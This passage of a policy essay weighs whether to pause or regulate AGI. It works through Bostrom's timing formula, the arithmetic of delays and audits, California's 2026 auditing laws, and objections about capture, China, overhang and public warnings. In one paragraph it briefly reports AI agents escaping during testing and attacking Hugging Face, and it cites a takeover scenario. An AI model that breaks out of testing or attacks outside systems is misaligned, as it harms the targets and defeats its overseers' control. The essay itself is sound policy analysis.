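Jones also finds that people who care more about the future should sometimes take bigger risks. If AI brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent. This happens because the model compares using AI now with never using it, so rejecting AI means that all later generations live shorter lives. If people could have the same AI more safely in twenty years, those who care most about the future would wait. Jones says that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden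 (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in his code, found that some pause was best in certain cases.

Bostrom makes the strongest argument for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is offered a risky operation. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which means about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching it would lengthen the average remaining life if *x*, the chance that it kills everyone, is below 97 per cent, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

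This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then a starting risk of 5 per cent calls for an immediate launch, 20 per cent for a wait of about eight months, and 50 per cent for about nine years.

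The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It sets the yearly death rate at 2.5 per cent, because people have 40 years left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Most people with decades left are unlikely to die in the next year, so fewer than a third as many people would die during a one-year delay as the formula assumes. The error is smaller for long delays, because the people now alive become more likely to die as they age.

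Some readers objected to counting only people who are alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that others would use the calculation to defend acceleration, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that counting only living people isn't his complete position, but that he thinks the view is worth studying as part of a more plausible one. Another reply was that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. That is accurate, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

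### One year's delay, worked out

A one-year delay is worth it if the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the benefits lost in that year. Bostrom's assumptions are generous to AI, which makes delay harder to justify.

If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, and each of them could live another 1,400 years, about 11.5 trillion years of life are at stake. Delaying AI by a year would lose about 87 billion of those years, because 62 million people would die during the delay. That is 0.76 per cent of the total, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.76 percentage points. The threshold is similar if the benefits of AI are more modest. If AI gave people 20 extra years and made life twice as good, everyone who survived the delay would miss a year of the better life, and the threshold would be about one percentage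 point.

Counting future generations lowers the threshold. If people survive for another 10,000 years, with 130 million births a year and ordinary lives of 80 years, about 104 trillion more years of life are at stake, while the loss from delay hardly changes. The threshold falls to about 0.075 points, a tenth of what it was, and would be lower still if humanity lasted longer.

The table assumes again that a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk.

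| Initial risk | Fall in one year | Worth it for people now alive? | Worth it with future generations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.038 points | No | No |
| 5% (researchers, first wording) | 0.5 points | No | Yes |
| 10% (researchers, second wording) | 1 point | Yes | Yes |
| 25% (Amodei, if he meant catastrophe) | 2.5 points | Yes | Yes |

People who disagree about a pause may therefore disagree about the risk, how much future generations matter, or both. The figure of a tenth is also a guess. If a pause stopped safety research too, the risk wouldn't fall at all. Bostrom adds that a pause could make things worse if chips and algorithms kept improving during it, because AI might then advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

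The benefit of a year's delay also depends on when it comes. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing about it. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for some months, or perhaps a few years, before full use. Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). But the paper also gives a reason to legislate early. A late pause would come when the companies had most to gain by carrying on, and a government could impose it only if it already had the legal power. If Bengio is right that laws take years, legislators would have to create that power well before anyone needed it.

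Milder rules are much easier to justify. An independent audit that delayed AGI by two weeks would do about a twenty-sixth as much harm as a year's delay, so it would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10 per cent, the audit would have to prevent about one catastrophe in 340. If the superforecasters are right, it would have to prevent one in 13, which would be difficult but not absurd. On these numbers, even someone who rejects a pause and counts only people now alive can have good reason to want compulsory audits.

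## The case against regulating, and the replies

Someone can believe that AGI might kill everyone and still oppose regulating it. Many opponents argue less about the danger than about what governments, companies and rival countries would do once a law existed. Others think the danger is exaggerated because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to adapt to it as they did to electricity.

### Whether governments can regulate AI well

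Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, grants that AI companies may put the world at risk but denies that governments would make it safer. He thinks politicians gain from short-term thinking, military competition with other countries, and favours to small, well-organised groups. Nearly all the harm of extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects politicians to ignore it, as he thinks they have ignored public debt and climate change.

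His main example is nuclear technology. Governments regulated it strictly, and the civilian industry stagnated while the same governments raced to build bombs. He expects them to go on developing military AI whatever rules they impose on companies, so regulation could slow the useful applications without restricting the most dangerous ones.

Tabarrok also warns that a successful campaign can do harm. The environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve it. He says the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, and so holds back clean energy. He fears that permits for AI models would backfire in a similar way.

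The economist John Cochrane emphasises regulators' ignorance more than their bad incentives. In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), he argues that nobody foresaw the social effects of the printing press, the car or the internet, so a regulator who tried to prevent harm in advance would have prevented the wrong things. He would rather let companies compete and deal with problems as they appear. That approach has usually worked, but it depends on people surviving the first serious mistake.

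Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Tabarrok that supporters of AGI regulation know how often regulation fails, but support it because they think a world that doesn't regulate AGI is in more danger. He compared regulating AGI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. On this view, a list of government failures proves little unless someone also says what will happen if companies build AGI with no rules.

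Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, distrusted this kind of argument. He thought the measures that very worried people consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, by making a totalitarian state possible or by giving control of AI to governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. People who put the risk at 10 per cent might therefore no longer be natural allies of people who put it above 80 per cent.

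Two people can agree about what a law would do but disagree about whether to support it, because they start with different estimates of the risk. Suppose a strict law removes a third of the risk from AI but adds five percentage points of new risk. Someone who puts the risk at 80 per cent without the law expects it to remove about 27 points and add 5, so she supports it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent expects the law to remove about 3 points and add 5, so he opposes it.

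Tabarrok's evidence about politicians has also become less discouraging. He describes a 2023 hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, then suggested Altman had meant the effect on jobs. Blumenthal later co-sponsored a bill with Josh Hawley that would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. Governments can acquire expertise, as Britain did by setting up an institute that tests frontier models, but this doesn't show they will use it well when a powerful company or their own army objects.

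Some supporters of a pause share Cochrane's low opinion of regulators but draw the opposite conclusion, because an official needs less skill to enforce a pause than to judge whether a company's tests are good enough. Kokotajlo made the related point that a pause is harder for companies to capture than a more complex rule. But a pause only postpones the need for competence. Someone still has to define which training runs the pause covers and later decide whether ending it is safe, which may be the hardest technical judgement of all.

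Kokotajlo's minimum proposal requires less from officials. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and publish a document explaining what goals and limits their AIs are supposed to have and why anyone should believe the AIs have them. Outside researchers could then find the weak arguments. The drawback, if the race model discussed earlier is right, is that rivals who can see each other's capabilities may take more risks.

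### Whether regulation protects the largest companies

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $5 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue loses 1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue loses all of it. The large company may welcome the rule because it removes a competitor. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern. In another form, the large company helps write a rule that it was going to follow anyway.

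There is some evidence of this from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the European Union began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent but were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

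California's two auditing laws of September 2026 look like a good test for AI because OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the compulsory audits in Illinois.

The first law, SB 813, requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the second law, as saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework".

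Despite that headline, neither law requires developers to have an audit. The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement. The two laws therefore can't burden small developers in the way described in the objection. The burden falls on auditors, who must pay fees, meet independence rules and keep their records for ten years. Accounting firms probably gain, since licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the requirements.

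Large developers also gain because they can more easily afford an approved kind of audit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour.

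The bill was originally much closer to regulatory capture. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version would have protected a developer from civil lawsuits over harm caused by its AI if a private organisation had certified the model. Legislators later removed that immunity.

Lawmakers later removed a provision that companies disliked, which created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for AI. It was still in the bill in July 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law has no state safety standards, and it replaces the commission with working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.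 The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and it approved the final one by 37 to 0.

The companion bill changed in a similar way. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early draft banned auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The law bans this only during the audit.

So these laws give some support to the fear of capture, but they suit the large developers by requiring almost nothing of them, rather than by keeping small rivals out, which is the usual concern. That may change, since Newsom signed an order nine days later that brought the deadlines forward to 2027. In the order, he also asked experts whether the state should place auditors inside frontier developers and verify that their models have a "kill switch".

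Audits could also fail because of who pays for them. SB 813 lets an auditor take money from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors paid by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had a second team check their work. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Anthropic, a frontier developer, suggests pooled or government funding for evaluators in its proposal for a federal law, a remedy that California left out of SB 813.

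Opponents of regulation also have commercial interests. The Business Software Alliance opposed both California laws, and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 813. Leading the Future, the network that backed Fiefia's opponent in Utah, gets money from investors in AI start-ups and from OpenAI's president. Yet OpenAI itself supported audits in California and Illinois. If safety rules were just a way to help the leading AI companies, we wouldn't expect one of them to be on both sides. A company's support is weak evidence against a rule, and its opposition is weak evidence for one.

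The Illinois audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which protects start-ups from the cost but would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model. TechNet's complaint that every state is inventing different audit rules also deserves an answer, because small firms are less able to follow several sets at once. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that a federal AI framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the state laws.

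### Abuse of power over AI

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would create the danger it was meant to prevent. He reasoned that if AI is as powerful as its critics fear, whoever is allowed to have it will have enormous power over everyone else, and people who want that power will try to control the licensed companies or the government that licenses them. Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the models widely available, so that many people could study them and build defences.

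His argument depends on defenders gaining more than attackers when everyone has the same tools. That is plausible for software, where thousands of people can find and repair a fault, but less plausible for biological weapons, because one successful attacker could do immense damage before anyone had a vaccine.

The best evidence for Howard's side comes from the US government's actions in 2026. In May, when the White House was considering compulsory review of new models, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's voluntary order in June only asked companies for access to their models up to thirty days before release. But De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the government used an export-control order that summer to shut down Anthropic's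 frontier models for nineteen days.

The government said it was protecting national security, but libertarian critics were sceptical, including Reason in *The White House vs. Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute, who thought the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Outsiders cannot easily check whether he was right, because the government has not published the tests it applies to new models.

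CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to disclose the test results or say which companies took part. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that this secrecy casts doubt on every decision, because people may suspect the government of approving a model as a favour to the company or blocking one as revenge. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

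Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the midterm elections, he urges legislators to choose light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, and notes that anything they pass would have to survive a presidential veto.

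An AI law would answer much of the objection if it set objective, published thresholds for which models the government may review and let a judge overrule the government's decisions. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but notes that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long had published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. A company could tell whether the rules covered its product even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI law could set similar thresholds for computing power or tested abilities.

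However, courts are slower than officials. Most lawsuits take longer than nineteen days, and American judges tend to defer to the president on national security. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over the testing framework, but a ruling could come long after those models are obsolete. A law would protect companies better if an emergency order expired within days unless a judge confirmed it.

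The nineteen-day shutdown also weakens the case against an AI law, because the government imposed it without one, using its existing powers over exports. A narrow statute could leave the executive with less discretion than it has now, if Congress also limited those powers.

Much stricter proposals are harder to defend in this way. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes that bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Any ban on superintelligence does need someone to monitor large collections of chips for as long as it lasts. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) warns that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department nationalise frontier AI. As introduced, however, the bill merely asked the department to give Congress options that could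 include nationalisation.

Some people support a pause because they fear tyranny. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Wei Dai wrote that he had arguably lived under totalitarianism and that his parents definitely had. He thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely, and wants a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Another commenter replied that governments would likely choose a selective pause, with approved companies and state projects continuing in secret. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a danger. He thought rules based on tests and precautions were especially likely to exempt the largest companies, and said he left OpenAI partly because he had become disillusioned about this.

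### Losing the lead to China

If the United States slows its developers down, China may build AGI first. This gives Americans who fear extinction, as well as those who fear Chinese power, a reason to worry, because a Chinese developer might take fewer precautions and the delay would then not have reduced the risk. CBS News reports that the White House keeps supporting advanced AI, despite warnings from inside the industry, because of the belief that America must outpace China.

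How much regulation would help China catch up depends on how long it delays American developers compared with their lead. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A one-year American pause could erase that lead, while a two-week audit would use up about a fifteenth of it.

Delays before release don't accumulate either, as long as the company can keep working. If the government holds every new model for a thirty-day review while its developer trains the next one, customers stay thirty days behind. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues that such reviews give China time to steal American technology and catch up. The article, an opinion piece relying on leaks to Axios, also says that the review limits employees' use of the new model. If that is true, the delay sets developers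 back further, because they increasingly use their models to build the next ones.

Companies also can't escape regulation by moving abroad as easily as the objection implies. California and the European Union apply their rules to developers who offer models there, wherever they trained them, so a company that moves its laboratory must still comply if it wants customers there. It could avoid a ban on training by moving, however, because such a ban applies where the training happens.

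China already regulates AI. Since August 2023, its government has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many public chatbots. These rules are mostly about political control and do little about AGI risk, but they show that China's leaders will burden their own industry when they fear losing control of something.

Supporters of regulation have three replies, and each has a weakness. One is to keep America's lead over China large through export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives American developers more room for precautions. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. If a government thinks the race is too close for safety rules, it should be reluctant to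 sell its rival advanced chips.

Another reply is that countries could check on one another. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method for verifying limits on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check the record. Governments would track the chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few factories can make them. The method would fail if a country had a secret supply of chips, or if developers found ways to build AGI with much less computing power.

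Earlier treaties show how much inspection matters. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and both countries destroyed the missiles it banned. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

The third reply is to negotiate. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither promised to limit what its companies build, so the dialogue doesn't yet make a pause safer. It does show that China will discuss the subject, though sceptics of Barten's plan had often dismissed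 such talks as hopeless. An agreement that lets each side see something the other would prefer to hide would be better evidence that negotiation can work.

### Progress stored up during a pause

Bostrom's worry that AI might leap forward after a pause depends on what continues during the pause. Factories may keep making chips, companies building data centres, and researchers finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. People in AI safety call this stored-up potential an overhang. If developers used all of it at once, they would have no time to learn from models of intermediate ability.

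Suppose the effective computing power behind the best model normally grows by a factor *g* each year, counting both chips and better methods. During a pause of *P* years, the power that developers could use grows by a smaller factor *h*. When the pause ends, the best model jumps by *h* to the power *P*, and progress is behind its old schedule by

*P* × (1 − ln *h* / ln *g*) years.

The table shows a two-year pause when computing power would normally quadruple each year.

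| Yearly growth in stored potential during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (nothing slows down) | 16 times | None |
| 2 times | 4 times | 1 year |
| None | No jump | 2 years |

The objection is strongest if nothing else slows down during the pause. In that case, if AGI would have arrived in five years, a two-year pause starting now would not postpone it. A two-year pause starting just before AGI would still postpone it by two years, because there would be no time left to catch up. This fits Kokotajlo's guess that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

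A long pause would reduce investment in chips, because companies buy them expecting to train better models. A pause might also slow research by forbidding the large experiments researchers need to find out which new methods work. But companies use the same chips to serve existing customers, and will keep buying them if demand keeps growing. Scarcity can encourage ingenuity too. The Chinese company DeepSeek became known for efficient training methods while export controls limited its access to the best chips.

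There is little historical evidence that technologies make large jumps after being held back. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped back to their old trend in this way and found no clear example. AI could be an exception, because few other technologies depend so heavily on an input that improves for separate commercial reasons.

Lawmakers could also design a pause to avoid most of this problem. They could limit the building of AI data centres as well as training, as Yudkowsky's treaty would, or end the pause in stages by allowing each new model only twice the computing power of the last. In the table's worst case, ending in stages would replace one sixteenfold jump with four doublings, with time for tests between them. But staged limits need a government that can resist pressure from companies with idle chips, and Tabarrok doubts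 that governments are competent enough.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as an ordinary technology, rather than a new kind of being that people must contain. They separate three steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people reorganise their work around those products. Even if the first step becomes very fast, the third takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

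On this view, people will have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best protection is resilience, making society able to withstand harm whichever AI system causes it. A hospital with good backups, for example, can survive a cyberattack by a person or a machine. Companies can also limit what an AI system may do, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and limits on open models because restricting AI to a few companies concentrates power and lets one failure affect everyone.

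They have explained that "normal" doesn't mean trivial. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI improves itself and takes over within a few years. Both sides agreed that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI pursue the intended goals, and that transparency, auditing and reporting are worthwhile.

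The events of 2026 fit parts of both views. The summer's break-ins made companies more careful before anything worse happened, as a believer in resilience would hope. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. Slow adoption protects people from AI that businesses haven't yet learned to use, but does much less to protect them from a system that escapes during testing.

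Slow adoption matters least inside the AI companies. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new system, but a frontier developer can start using its latest model for research on the day training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research still has to wait for experiments and real-world data. If AI does a growing share of the research while progress stays on its old trend, they are probably right about these limits. A sharp and lasting acceleration would be strong evidence against them, but outsiders would learn of it early only if companies had to report it.

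Resilience and regulation also overlap. When a company gives software makers early access to a model that finds security flaws, they can fix their programs before criminals get the same tool. Regulators could guarantee that time by requiring a short review before release. Preparing hospitals and power grids is useful whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction, but it wouldn't help people take back control from a system far more capable than they are.

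### Which measures each objection counts against

| Objection | Counts most against | Counts least against |
|---|---|---|
| Governments regulate badly | Licensing and detailed technical rules | Disclosure that lets outsiders judge |
| Rules protect large firms | Costly duties on every developer | Duties that apply only to large developers |
| Governments abuse their power | Licensing, emergency powers without a published test, and bans that need constant monitoring | Disclosure, and liability decided in court |
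| China takes the lead | A pause or ban in one country | Disclosure, short audits and verified treaties |
| Progress builds up during a pause | A pause that leaves chips and data centres alone | Disclosure, audits and liability |
| AI is a normal technology | Licensing, a pause or a ban | Incident reports and audits |

Only Tabarrok's argument and Cochrane's version of it come close to being a case against all regulation aimed at AGI risk. If officials will predictably misuse any power they receive, even a mild law could grow into a harmful one. The argument still depends on how dangerous AGI would be without regulation, which Tabarrok says little about. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, if correct, would remove the main reason for such laws, but they support some of the same measures as a way to test it.

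The other four objections concern how a law is written, and fixing one problem often makes another worse. A simple pause gives companies few rules to shape in their favor, but it raises the problems of China and stored-up progress. A treaty could address the China problem, but only by giving governments permanent power to inspect the world's most advanced computers. Licensing avoids a complete halt but gives officials the discretion that Cato and Howard fear.

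Disclosure and independent audits are the hardest measures to object to, mainly because they leave the developer in charge. An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer can publish the report and carry on unless another law lets someone stop it.

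## Whether warning the public makes the danger worse

Someone who thinks audits or even a pause would be wise can still want campaigners to keep quiet, because telling the public about AGI risk might increase the risk before any law passes, or make a good law harder to get.

### Inspiring people to build AGI

People who hear a warning that AGI could overpower humanity also learn that AGI would be extremely powerful. Some of them may decide to build it, for profit or because they don't trust whoever would otherwise build it first. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might make one. The letter helped start the research that became the Manhattan Project, though Germany never came close to building a bomb.

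Fear of AGI played a documented part in the founding of OpenAI. In a May 2015 email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first, so he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two of Musk's co-founders recalled his similar concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Altman, Musk and their co-founders launched OpenAI in December 2015.

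Musk reasoned the same way when he started xAI in 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that AGI seemed likely to happen, so he could be "either a spectator or a participant", and a spectator has little influence. Earlier that year Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his claims about interest in AGI and the decision to start OpenAI fit the emails well.

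It is harder to say how much later AGI would arrive if nobody had warned these men. Google was already working on it, and ordinary competition also brought in a lot of the money. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes how Microsoft's chief technology officer told his bosses that rivals' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. The email was about falling behind Google, which a company can fear without having heard about extinction.

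The warnings that influenced Altman and Musk also reached them through books and private conversations, years before most voters had heard of AGI. A campaign aimed at newspaper readers is less likely to inspire someone to start a new AI lab, because few readers can afford to. By 2026 those who could afford to already knew about AGI, and large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure, so they would learn almost nothing new from another article about the danger.

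Governments are the main exception. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. Its proposal shows how officials can accept that AGI would be powerful without accepting that nobody could control it. Campaigners can reduce this danger by choosing what to emphasise. Warning that China might get AGI first gives an American official a reason to hurry and, in the race model described earlier, would also increase the enmity that makes developers cut precautions. The official has much less reason to hurry if campaigners convince him that AGI would be just as dangerous in American hands.

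### Making researchers secretive

If the public treats AI researchers as villains, the researchers may stop talking to outsiders, including people who could help make their systems safe. Researchers who receive threats may also stop distinguishing the people who threaten them from safety researchers who share some of the same fears.

The LessWrong commenter who wanted an informed public to demand regulation had considered this objection. He thought that without public concern, safety research would stay far too small to solve the problem in time. He also thought that if the problem had no technical solution, regulation would matter more and researchers' goodwill would matter less.

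Some evidence supports the objection. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that threats have made executives reconsider both their personal security and how they talk about their products. Executives could become less boastful, less honest about dangers, or both. But developers were becoming secretive before the public turned against them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety.

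The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of the objection, that public hostility mainly drives researchers into silence. Hostility was higher than ever, yet more than 1,100 employees of AI firms publicly asked for a slower pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators.

The letter is still a limited test, because employees who had become more guarded would not have signed it, and those who did sign are a small minority of these companies' staff. Some people in the industry hide their sympathy. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes a British group of about 300 members that disrupts industry events and has an anonymous donor who works in AI.

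The commenter's claim about money has some support too. After the summer's break-ins, the British government offered £500 million for testing and cyber defence. Not all of that will pay for research on controlling AGI, but a government probably would not have offered it when hardly anyone was worried.

Public pressure can also produce rules against secrecy, such as California's protection for whistleblowers. But a law that makes companies report accidents still can't make an engineer phone a safety researcher at another organisation about a strange result that might mean nothing.

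### Turning AI into a party issue

Once one party's leaders adopt a cause, voters in the other party may turn against it because of who supports it. In the United States, this opposition usually blocks legislation, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and one party rarely has that many.

People most fear a repeat of what happened with climate change. Gallup found in the late 1990s that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The parties' views diverged even though the evidence had improved and scientists had become more certain.

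So far AI has not followed this pattern. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021. By 2025 Democrats had caught up, and about half of each party was more concerned than excited. The parties differ more on what to do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll from autumn 2026, Democrats were 19 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want stricter rules, though most Republicans wanted them too. Pollsters did not ask the same question in earlier years, so we can't tell whether that gap is growing.

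The parties' leaders are further apart than their voters. Trump prefers to let AI companies police themselves, while leading House Democrats have called for a moratorium on data centres. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, notes that most political scientists think leaders shape public opinion more than the public shapes theirs. If that holds for AI, Republican voters should gradually move towards Trump's position. They had not simply adopted it by October 2026, but the partisan split over climate took about ten years to develop.

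A partisan split over AI is less likely because Josh Hawley and other Republican senators have proposed AI rules of their own, Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Republicans who want to regulate AI can therefore find allies in their own party, which became hard for Republicans worried about the climate.

AI would enter party politics even if campaigners kept quiet about extinction, because voters already care about jobs and electricity bills. But campaigners can choose which politicians they work with. A movement whose best-known demand comes from Bernie Sanders will find it harder to win Republican votes, even if many Republicans support the demand in polls that don't mention him.

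### Warnings that don't come true

People stop listening to someone who keeps predicting disasters that never happen. There is good evidence of this for tornadoes. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American areas with more false warnings had more deaths and injuries when a tornado struck, probably because fewer people took shelter.

Sceptics already have examples from AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would misuse it to write fake news. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. People have mocked the original warning ever since. Other warnings have deadlines that are still to come. Jacob Coxon warned when he resigned from Anthropic that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that hasn't happened by 2031,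 his warning will look like a failed prediction, because few people will remember that he only said it could happen.

A disaster that someone prevented looks the same as a false alarm. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing programs that stored years as two digits and might fail in 2000. When very little went wrong, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been a myth. Comparing countries provided some evidence. Italy had done much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which supports the sceptics, although Italians benefited from software that other people had repaired. No such comparison is possible for AGI risk, because a catastrophe would not be confined to the countries that failed to prepare.

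How much quiet years should change someone's mind about the campaigners' warnings depends on whether a law removed the danger. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the campaigners are right, and that if they are, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year. With no law in place, five years without a catastrophe would have a 59 per cent chance of happening if the campaigners were right (0.9 to the fifth power) and would be certain if they were wrong, so Anna should lower her 40 per cent to about 28. But if a law had removed the danger at the start, five quiet years would have been certain either way, and she should still say 40. Anna therefore needs to know whether the law worked, which people will be arguing about.

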